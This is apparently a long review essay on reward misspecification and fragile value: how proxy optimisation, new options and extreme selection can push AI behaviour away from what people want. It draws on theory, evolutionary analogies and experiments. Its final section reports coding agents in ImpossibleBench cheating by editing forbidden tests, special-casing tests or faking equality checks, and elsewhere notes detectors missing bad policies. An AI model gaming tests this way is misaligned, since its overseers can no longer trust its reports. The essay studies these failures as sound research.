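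The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that if developers penalise KL divergence at a fixed rate, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, and the quality of the answers may grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. Once the average reward is large, a chatbot under that limit gains more reward by making its rare extreme answers more extreme than by giving good answers. Capping the reward would prevent this but can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward stopped rising beyond some profit would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses.

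Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open models, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a chatbot. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (the pieces of text that language models work with) were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one beat the chatbot's average by only about 2 points, and the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that a version writing it 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 from the original.

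These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed as well, though the search covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. But light tails didn't prevent the decline measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where answers eventually got worse as training pushed the reward higher. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the quality of the answers. The 2022 paper also warns that its curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

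All these results assume that further options come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That is reasonable for a chatbot that considers a thousand answers instead of ten, but not for a new technology, which can create options that were impossible before. A chemist who surveyed the sweetness and calories of every food available in 1800 could have described the tail of that distribution perfectly without learning anything about later synthetic sweeteners such as sucralose.

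### Sharing out a budget

Greater ability can also mean more resources to divide among several uses. The earlier target for joy and satisfaction, $\sqrt{ab}$, reaches its best score of $0.5B$ when an agent splits a budget $B$ equally between the two goods. Suppose the agent's drive overvalues the first good by 10%.

If the drive is $1.1a + b$, each unit of budget adds more to the drive when the agent spends it on the first good, so the agent spends everything there. Then $b = 0$ and the target is zero, whatever the budget. If the drive is $1.1\ln a + \ln b$, each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, so the agent spends 52.4% of its budget on the first good and 47.6% on the second. The target then loses about 0.1%.

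So the same 10% error can be ruinous or trivial, depending on how quickly the drive's returns from each good diminish. Between these extremes, a drive of $1.1a^{0.9} + b^{0.9}$ loses about 10% of the best possible result, and one with exponents of 0.99 loses 98%. We therefore can't answer Grace's question about an AI that slightly overvalues joy until we know how much the AI values more joy when it already has plenty.

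In all these examples the percentage lost stays the same as the budget grows, but it can also increase. A drive of $a + 10\ln b$ makes the agent buy exactly 10 units of the second good and spend the rest on the first. With a budget of 20, it splits the money equally, which is the best split for the target. With a budget of 1,000, the target's score is 99.5 out of a possible 500. With a million, it is about 3,160 out of a possible 500,000, or 0.6%. The target's score still rises throughout, so people who depended on this agent would keep getting better off, even though they would eventually miss out on almost all the benefit they could have had.

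### What the drive leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a much more pessimistic result about drives that entirely omit something a person cares about. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ of them. The attributes compete under a shared constraint, such as limited resources, and each has a minimum value.

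If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this alone "may not even be suboptimal", since the gains could outweigh the losses.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person must end up worse off. For any chosen level of welfare, however low, a state is acceptable if it is possible and at least that good. The first condition is that the acceptable states form a *compact* set, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. One of the acceptable states must then score highest on the proxy. The second condition is that some missing attribute has a low enough floor that the robot can still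 cut it from that state and raise an attribute the proxy counts. This raises the proxy's score, so the new state can't be acceptable. A robot that keeps improving the proxy must therefore eventually push welfare below the chosen level.

Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds, given some technical assumptions, if the benefit of raising an attribute, relative to the resources it uses up, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but optimise only the first two because those are easier to measure. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they optimise.

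In this theorem, the set of possible states never grows, and the robot only gets further through it. The earlier target $\sqrt{ab}$ can show what greater ability would add. Suppose the agent wants only $a$, but can't push $b$ below 10. With a budget of 100, the target's score is $\sqrt{90 \times 10} = 30$. With a budget of 10,000, it is 316. If the agent also finds a way to cut $b$ to 0.001, the score falls to 3.2. The larger budget helped the person, but the ability to cut $b$ further did far more harm. Today, laws and physical limits keep much of what people value from falling below a certain level, but a superintelligence might be able to get past many of them.

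The theorem applies most directly to an AI that completely lacks some human value, which Yudkowsky and Soares no longer expect to be the main problem. But an AI that adopts a counterfeit of a value can end up lacking the real one. Once an AI has switched to counterfeit joy, as in the earlier example, real joy is like an attribute that the proxy never counted, and the AI gains by taking away any resources that support it.

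Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out how people could avoid the loss. If the robot must leave the missing attributes exactly as they are, any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain for the person. This requirement is hard to specify when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

Alternatively, people could keep updating the proxy. If the robot might destroy things for no benefit, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. But if it is efficient, meaning it gives up attributes missing from the proxy only to gain more of those it is pursuing, people can have it pursue the attributes they currently care about most, let it work for a while, and choose again as their priorities change. Each round is guaranteed to help if the robot doesn't change the world too fast for people to react. If people also require it to keep all other attributes unchanged in each round, and choose the right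 attributes to pursue each time, the process converges on the best possible state.

These guarantees support the view that training can keep up with an AI's growing options. They require people to see what the robot has done, to know what they care about most, and to stay able to change its goals. The guarantees would not apply if an AI's ability jumped suddenly, as Soares expects, because that would exceed the speed limit, or if the AI resisted people's attempts to correct it.

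### Why a corner need not be bad

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the best solutions tend to be extreme. In a footnote in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they support this by quoting Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others "to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an extreme solution is certain when the objective is linear and the possible solutions form a convex polygon (a flat shape with straight sides and no dents). They suggest that many practical problems are similar enough for something like this to hold.

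The theorem about polygons is correct. Along any straight line across the shape, a linear objective rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so some corner always does at least as well as any other point. For example, an agent with the drive $1.1a + b$ ends up at the corner where it spends its whole budget on the first good.

But the theorem doesn't determine the corner's value to anyone else. If the target in that example were $a + b$ instead of $\sqrt{ab}$, the same corner would be one of the best possible outcomes, with no shortfall. The corner is terrible only because people need some of both goods. The argument therefore requires a premise about the target, such as the diminishing returns in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

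Russell's warning also applies only if the agent has a reason to push the ignored variables somewhere. If a variable doesn't affect the objective and uses no resources that the objective needs, all its values are equally good, and the agent has no reason to prefer an extreme one. The warning is much stronger when the variables compete for something, as they must under the shared constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. And if the agent's own drives have diminishing returns, its favourite option may not be at a corner, as the 52–48 split shows.

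An option with many features is also very likely to be extreme in at least one of them. Suppose an option has 100 independent features, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An option picked at random has an 87% chance of scoring below 0.01 or above 0.99 on at least one feature. Most of these options could still be good. The argument holds only if the options are extreme in features that people care about, and in the direction that hurts them.

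Carlsmith has not yet seen the theory behind fragile value worked out rigorously, and he wants more precision about when the problem should arise. He counts Russell's passage and the polygon footnote among the vague gestures towards the theory, which is fair to the footnote. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the results on tails are rigorous, but each assumes a particular kind of error, and whether a trained AI would have that kind is an empirical question. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out a related omission in several papers on Goodhart's law. None of them directly examines which models could be informative about extinction, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do connect the law to AI's effect on humanity.

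In the counterfeit model, for instance, the result depends almost entirely on the invented rate of one counterfeit in 10,000 options. If the rate were one in a billion, an agent with a million options would score 4.37 on the target instead of 0. Choosing between those rates requires evidence about what new options are like.

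## What new options did to human wants

Natural selection shaped human drives when people had few options, and technology has since given them many that their ancestors lacked. Both sides of the debate cite the result as evidence. Soares, quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, says that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, since they can't reason about how either spreads their genes. He says people can reason about this, but they didn't start doing either in order to spread their genes. "Instead, they invent condoms", and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

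A species that cared only about spreading its genes would be very different from ours. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines that women past menopause in such a species would look after their grandchildren until illness made them a net burden, and would then kill themselves. People have never lived like this, so human preferences differed from what would best spread their genes long before modern technology. The argument depends on whether new options made that difference more harmful to reproduction.

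### How far births have fallen

The average woman had about 4.9 children in the 1950s, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026). The United Nations gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 in its 2024 estimates. A country with low child mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its population steady without migration. Only four countries were below that level in 1950, and La Nouvelle Tribune now counts 136 countries and territories below it.

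Fertility in the world as a whole may also have just fallen below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, because mortality and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries, and calculate that the actual rate is now at most 2.19. They admit that the difference is within measurement error. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the UN's central projection puts the drop below replacement about two decades from now.

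Very low birth rates are no longer confined to rich countries. According to Qazinform, women in 2025 averaged 0.87 births in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and 1.51 in Mexico, all below the 2024 rate of 1.6 in the much richer United States. Sub-Saharan Africa still averages about four. Some of the lowest rates are in wealthy places such as South Korea (0.76) and Hong Kong (0.75), so these figures show little sign that births recover once a country becomes rich. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also find no clear sign that the worldwide decline is levelling off.

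It is hard to say how much of this is due to contraception. Demographers list wider access to it among the causes, along with longer schooling for women, later marriage, housing costs and economic uncertainty. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that none of the explanations they considered, including housing, government policy, social norms and smartphones, could account for the decline by itself. They speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and reduced the drawbacks of childlessness.

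People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, cites anthropologists who found that the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one study ended in infanticide. Modern contraception made it far easier to act on an existing wish for fewer children. People who use it are like dieters who choose sucralose, in that they pursue a deliberate aim as well as satisfying a drive.

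### Whether evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human evolution is an example of alignment going well. There were 8.2 billion people in 2024, and the United Nations (2024) expects about 10.3 billion by the mid-2080s. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He doesn't think it matters that many individuals have no children, because natural selection works by trying many variants, most of which fail.

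If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, Cannell would expect archaeologists to have found the ruins of extinct intelligent species, and they haven't found any. One commenter replies that intelligent species may be rare. Cannell accepts that we wouldn't be here if our own ancestors had stopped reproducing, which makes our survival weaker evidence than it appears.

Other commenters object that natural selection doesn't favour large populations. Within a species, it favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy of it makes every member of the species have slightly fewer. The gene will spread until every member carries it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the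 species more numerous.

Another commenter thinks this measure gives absurd results. A gene could get a perfect score by reducing a species from a million animals to ten, as long as all ten carried it. Cannell argues that selection also operates between groups and species, where numbers matter. His critics reply that selection between groups is much weaker than selection within them.

The choice of measure makes a large difference to how well people appear to have done.

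| Measure | Human record |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 8.2 billion in 2024, and still growing |
| Births per woman | 4.9 in the 1950s, about 2.25 now |
| Surviving children per woman | About 2 for most of prehistory, slightly more than 2 now |
| Surviving children, compared with how many parents could raise | At least 2.5 fewer per woman now, probably a much smaller gap in prehistory |

The third row follows from how slowly the population grew in prehistory. If a population stays about the same size for thousands of years, women must average about two children who survive to adulthood, however many they give birth to. The last row assumes that parents today could have as many children as parents did in the 1950s, and that modern medicine would keep nearly all of them alive.

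By these figures, what people choose scores about the same on the target as it did in prehistory, while the best available score has roughly doubled. The shortfall grew because people became able to raise more children and mostly didn't. It is larger still for men, since a man could father a great many children by donating sperm. One commenter says that men who wanted above all to spread their genes might pay their life savings for the chance to donate.

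In the countries with the lowest birth rates, reproduction itself, which evolution selected for, has fallen. At Thailand's current birth rate, each generation would be only about 40% as large as the one before.

Natural selection could eventually reverse this. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that averages 4.9 children, while everyone else averages 2.25. If survival rates are the same and children always copy their parents, the group will make up about 70% of the population after ten generations, or roughly 250 years. Groups like the Amish have unusually large families. But children often don't copy their parents, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a long-term decline in fertility in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. Culture and technology can also change many times in 250 years.

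Soares thinks the human example would be discouraging even if the population kept growing. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he says people regularly give up some reproductive success for other things they value. He expects that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way ours include reproductive success. Cannell concludes instead that an AI misaligned to this degree would leave humanity alive and enormously better off.

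They also disagree about what could still happen. If people one day moved their minds onto computers and stopped having biological children, the number of copies of human DNA might fall to zero. Cannell replies that it would be circular to count a failure that hasn't happened as evidence that alignment is hard. He is right, but we also can't tell from the record so far exactly what evolution's target was. One commenter points out that the record fits equally well with a target of copying DNA in the physical world, copying it in accurate simulations, or copying anything that does the same job. These targets would lead to different outcomes only if people gained the technology to meet one without meeting the others.

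### Whether evolution had a single target

Sotala doubts that evolution was optimising people for reproductive success. His main example is the peppered moth. Birds in England used to catch dark moths more easily, so most of the moths were light. When factory soot blackened the cities, dark moths became harder to see and more common. When the pollution fell, light moths took over again. Sotala says that selection favoured different colours at different times, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured them.

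On this view, natural selection gave people many separate wants, including the wants to have sex, have children and take care of them. We still have all these wants and weigh them against each other much as our ancestors did. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 78% of the people polled either had children or wanted them.

A population with that figure can still shrink rapidly. If 78% of women had two children each and the rest had none, the average would be 1.56. Those who had children would need about 2.7 each to bring the average up to 2.1.

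Sotala also mentions Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, who had smaller families than farmers because children were more of a burden to them. If so, people today might be responding to their surroundings as they evolved to. But any foraging population that lasted must have averaged about two surviving children per woman, and women in Colombia now average about half that many births. Even if people still have the same wants, those wants now lead to a very different result.

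More generally, one commenter argues that the argument from evolution is about old drives having different consequences in new surroundings, so it doesn't require new drives to appear. The commenter also thinks the moths did have a constant target, which was to survive and reproduce. Similarly, when AlphaGo learned Go by playing against versions of itself, the tactics that worked kept changing as its opponents improved, but training always rewarded it for winning.

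In reply, Sotala accepts that a drive can keep operating after its results stop matching the purpose it evolved for. But he rejects the claim that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training that we would hardly recognise it. He thinks an AI trained for one goal from the beginning should keep to it better than people did, since evolution gave people a mixture of goals.

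The commenter thinks the weak claim is enough for the case against AI. It does establish that training can fail to carry over, but how badly it fails depends on which new options appear and how much the AI prefers them. We can't learn that about an AI from human birth rates.

### Ice cream and bear fat

Birth rates are also an awkward test because raising children takes a lot of time and money, so people may have fewer than they would like. Food shows a drive more directly. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the tastiest foods we can now make are so unhealthy that eating nothing else would make it harder to find a mate and have children. But few people eat only those foods, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what we eat.

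Yudkowsky used to say that no food in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A commenter on Pope's post replied that people could have poured honey over animal fat. Honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is almost pure fat, so mixing them equally gives 41% sugar and 50% fat, compared with about 20% sugar and 10% fat in ice cream. Mixing 30% honey with 70% fat also gives more salt than ice cream has. Yudkowsky conceded the point. It also weakens the similar claim about candy bars.

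He thought the analogy still worked in a different form. People like ice cream partly because it is cold, and nothing obvious about the ancestral environment would have led anyone to predict that. The original example was meant to show that new options can satisfy a drive more strongly than anything our ancestors had. This version shows instead that it is hard to guess which option people will like best, but an AI's favourite could be hard to guess and still be good for us.

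The honey also counts against the idea that drives are usually best satisfied at an extreme. If people wanted as much sugar and fat as possible, they would prefer the honey mixture to ice cream. But when experimenters adjusted ice cream to suit people's tastes, the favourite had about 15% sugar and 15% fat. Another commenter noticed that melted ice cream and lukewarm cola taste far too sweet. He guessed that people evolved to reject very sweet food, and that chilling it lets them eat more sugar before they reject it. If he is right, ice cream partly bypasses a limit on the drive for sweetness.

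In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who study human evolution and predict that people will enjoy raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but who fail to predict ice cream.

In *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025), Signore Galilei tried to find out whether the aliens were wrong. Galilei bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it with honey, salt flakes, bread and crackers at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. About ten people tried it, and six scored both the bear fat and ice cream out of 10. The bear fat got 10, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 7, and the ice cream got 10, 10, 9, 9, 7 and 6. Both averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred bear fat and one scored them equally.

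Six volunteers can't tell us much about human taste. They had chosen to try bear fat, may have enjoyed the novelty, and were comparing it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky suspected that some of them wanted to prove him wrong, and asked why nobody was selling the snack if it was so good. One reason may be that bears are much harder to farm than cows. Shops sell what is cheap to produce as well as what people like, so ice cream's popularity doesn't prove that people like it best.

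Another commenter pointed out that this could turn the example against Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose people prefer bear fat with honey, and eat ice cream only because it is easier to make. A more powerful civilisation would then switch to bear fat, as the aliens predicted from our evolution, so more options would make our choices easier to predict from our origins. The tasting was far too small to show that people have this preference, but it does show the aliens' guess was not absurd.

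Experience can also change tastes. One person who had eaten sweets without restraint while trying to lose weight felt so ill that he came to find frosting disgusting and no longer had a craving to resist. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates that learned preferences don't stay fixed while new foods appear, and that they can move closer to what is good for the person.

### How AI training differs from evolution

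Evolution can correct human drives only by changing which genes people pass on, and this happens once a generation, or roughly every 20 years. About three generations have passed since the 1950s, so evolution has had almost no chance to adapt those drives to modern contraception. Developers can update a model every second during training and can retrain it within days if they find a problem.

Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human abilities grew so suddenly because people learn much faster than their genes can change. For a long time, most of what people learned died with them. Once culture let them pass it on, knowledge built up far faster than evolution could respond. Pope doesn't think AI research has a similar reserve of learning ability, about a billion times what it already uses, that it could suddenly release.

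Faster updates help only if they change how the AI will behave with options it hasn't met yet. Human drives evolved in the ancestral environment and worked there, but then the environment changed greatly. A developer who updates a model a million times on familiar tasks could run into the same problem. The speed of retraining matters relative to the speed at which new options appear, and a superintelligence might invent new things within days.

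Developers can also do things that evolution couldn't do at any speed. They can imagine some of the options an AI will have later and build test situations that contain them, whereas natural selection couldn't prepare humans for contraception before it existed. They can also examine the AI's internal workings for signs of unwanted drives, though their methods for reading those drives are still poor.

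Natural selection had one advantage over a human trainer. It depended on how many descendants people actually had, whereas a human trainer can give an AI a high score for work that only looks good.

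## Experiments that vary a learner's ability or range of actions

In human history, contraception, schooling and wealth spread at about the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of new options. AI researchers can change one kind of power at a time and score the proxy and the target separately. Some train several agents of different ability and compare them. Others take one trained system and change what it can do or choose from, which more directly tests whether the same drives lead further from the target as options increase.

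### Larger networks and finer controls

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and the video game Riverraid. For each simulation they wrote a true reward, representing what a designer would want, and trained agents on proxies that differed from it, nine in all. They also varied the agents' power, mainly by making the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger.

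Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. For four of these, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

One of the sudden changes happened in a traffic simulation much like the one in which Laidlaw and colleagues' cars blocked the on-ramps. Average speed was again the proxy for short journeys. A network controlled the acceleration of a car trying to join a motorway, using the positions and speeds of nearby cars. With a small network, the car merged and slowed the others slightly, but with a larger one it stopped on the ramp and never merged.

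An invented example shows why stopping scores well. Suppose nine cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of motorway and a tenth is on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten average 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. If it stops, the other nine average 30 metres per second and take about 33 seconds, while the tenth sits still for the ten minutes the simulation lasts. Stopping therefore raises the average speed from 25 to 27 metres per second but lengthens the average journey from 40 to 90 seconds.

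A car could stop whatever the size of its network. The larger networks found a way of driving that the smaller ones hadn't, so they were better at searching but had no new physical abilities.

Pan and colleagues also kept the network's size fixed and varied how finely it could control the car, by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. Halving the step enlarges the option set, because it keeps every action the car already had and adds new ones in between. With finer control, the average speed, which was the agent's own measure of success, stayed about the same, but the true reward fell, so the results were clearly worse for people.

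Greater ability didn't always hurt performance on the intended goal. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the intended goal was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

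Two of the five harmful cases count as harmful only under a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They earned a lower true reward because it also counted the political damage from restricting people before an outbreak was visible. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. They did worse because the true reward was based on the patient's total cost, though many patients would prefer their treatment.

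The sudden changes are more worrying for anyone who hopes to correct an AI as it improves, because tests on smaller networks gave little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they reported results for was less than 60% likely, on at least one task, to rate a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

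Every network trained on the proxy reward from the start, so a car that stopped on the ramp was doing what its training rewarded. These experiments therefore show a growing gap between a reward function and what its designer intended. They don't show that the agents had preferences of their own, or how an agent with existing drives would behave if it gained new options after training.

### Keys with nothing to open

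*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the CoinRun experiment, in which an AI ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. It also describes the closest laboratory match to a drive formed under a limited range of options. In this task, an agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

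Each key could open only one chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open another chest. In the test mazes the ratio was reversed, and half the keys were useless. The trained agent still took detours to pick up all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen.

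Training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay. A 100-step detour to fetch useless keys therefore cuts the value of the remaining chests by about 10%, since $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. An agent that chases the pictures until time runs out loses those chests completely.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reuses the task and explains why training doesn't reveal the problem. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake collects them a little too early but still opens chests. The same preference leads to long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

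The agent's network was the same in training and testing, and only its surroundings changed. The gap grew because keys, which the agent was drawn to, became plentiful, much as sugar did for people. But the test mazes contained no new kinds of object, so the experiment has no equivalent of sucralose. The harm was also limited, because each maze had a finite number of keys and the agent usually still opened chests.

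It is less clear that the agent preferred keys. Langosco and colleagues propose checking this by testing whether a goal explains an agent's movements better than a fixed set of reactions does. The test worked on simple routes that they generated in a small grid, but they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

Langosco and colleagues also found a reason to be careful about assuming that such an agent has one consistent preference. The CoinRun system had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The researchers add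 that their work doesn't demonstrate that agents learn to search internally for ways to achieve a goal.

Varying the coin's position in as few as 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect it wherever it appeared. This supports Grace and Pope, since a drive learned from a limited range of positions carried over to a much wider one.

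A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner, and gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large. In each of these cases, the researchers also knew which feature to vary, but developers can't vary a feature of a future invention they haven't thought of.

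### Choosing from more answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied something close to an agent picking its favourite from a growing set of options. A chatbot writes $n$ answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The answers are the options, and the reward model's scores serve as the learned preference.

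Asking people to judge so many answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used the score from another reward model, with 6 billion weights, as the target. They called this the gold model, and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on about 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers.

They measured how far the chosen answers departed from the chatbot's usual ones by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. When a proxy picks the best of $n$ answers, that divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The average gold score, measured from the chatbot's starting point, followed the curve

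$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

When they instead used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot on the proxy's scores, it followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ mainly controls how quickly answers improve at first, and $\beta$ controls how strongly further selection offsets that improvement. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger $d$ than best-of-$n$ for a similar effect, so $d$ can't be used to compare the two methods.

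For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.25 for a small proxy model and 0.125 for a larger one. (These values are invented.)

| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score, small proxy | Gold score, larger proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

With the small proxy, the chosen answers get better until there are about 150 to choose from, and then get worse. The best available answer can't get worse as the set grows, so beyond that point the chosen answers must fall further short of it. With the larger proxy, the chosen answers are still improving when there are 60,000 to choose from.

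The general shape is well supported. The three researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, because heavily selected answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Two of their findings suggest that the gap can stay bounded. First, larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so more selection was possible before the answers got worse. Second, using a larger, more able chatbot to produce the options did not in itself widen the gap. With chatbots of 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between the proxy's score and the gold score was almost the same. The larger chatbot gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with.

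That evidence comes from only two sizes of chatbot, both weak by today's standards and unable to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh judgements and retraining the proxy at regular intervals. Under some simplifying assumptions, $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning that together cover the same distance $d$ would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount. This supports the view that training can keep up, but they didn't test the prediction.

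Later work has looked at how much the data limit the benefit of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons between answers, $K$ the KL divergence that the developers allow, and $p$ the chance that any given answer suits a particular question. They prove that the average gain in true score, however cleverly anyone uses the data, is at most

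$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 600 comparisons can support a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons a gain of at most 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain. In this model, the score of the best possible answer keeps rising as the number of possible answers grows, so the gap between the best answer and the chosen one can grow without limit even if the chosen one never gets worse.

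The theorem treats each answer's score as independent of the others, so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models learn general features that apply to new answers. Even so, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best true score they could reach by selection grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. More data would help an AI that slightly misjudges people's values, as Grace expects, but each further improvement could require far more data.

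Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with answers improving and then getting worse. The less capable models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which is another case in which greater ability made a drive more accurate.

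But size doesn't guarantee this when the models also differ in other ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the model. Each model preferred the good answer between 68% and 84% of the time on average. The largest, with 20 billion weights, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories. Every model had at least one weak category, and one model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time in its worst category.

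### Programming tasks that can be passed only by cheating

A coding agent can edit files and run programs, which a chatbot picking from a list can't. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave such agents programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written instructions. For instance, a test might expect 3 when a correct program would return 2. The agents were supposed to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed all the tests had cheated.

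Some agents edited the tests, although they had been told not to. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test and gave the answer needed to pass it. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on large software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the contradictory tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the simpler one-file tasks with one wrong expected answer.

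More capable models generally cheated more. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7, so the trend didn't hold among Anthropic's models. Ability may also affect the results simply because an agent needs some skill to cheat successfully. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because they had to understand less of the code.

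Zhong and colleagues also changed the conditions while keeping the models the same.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much stricter instructions, one-file tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Much stricter instructions, one-file tasks | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
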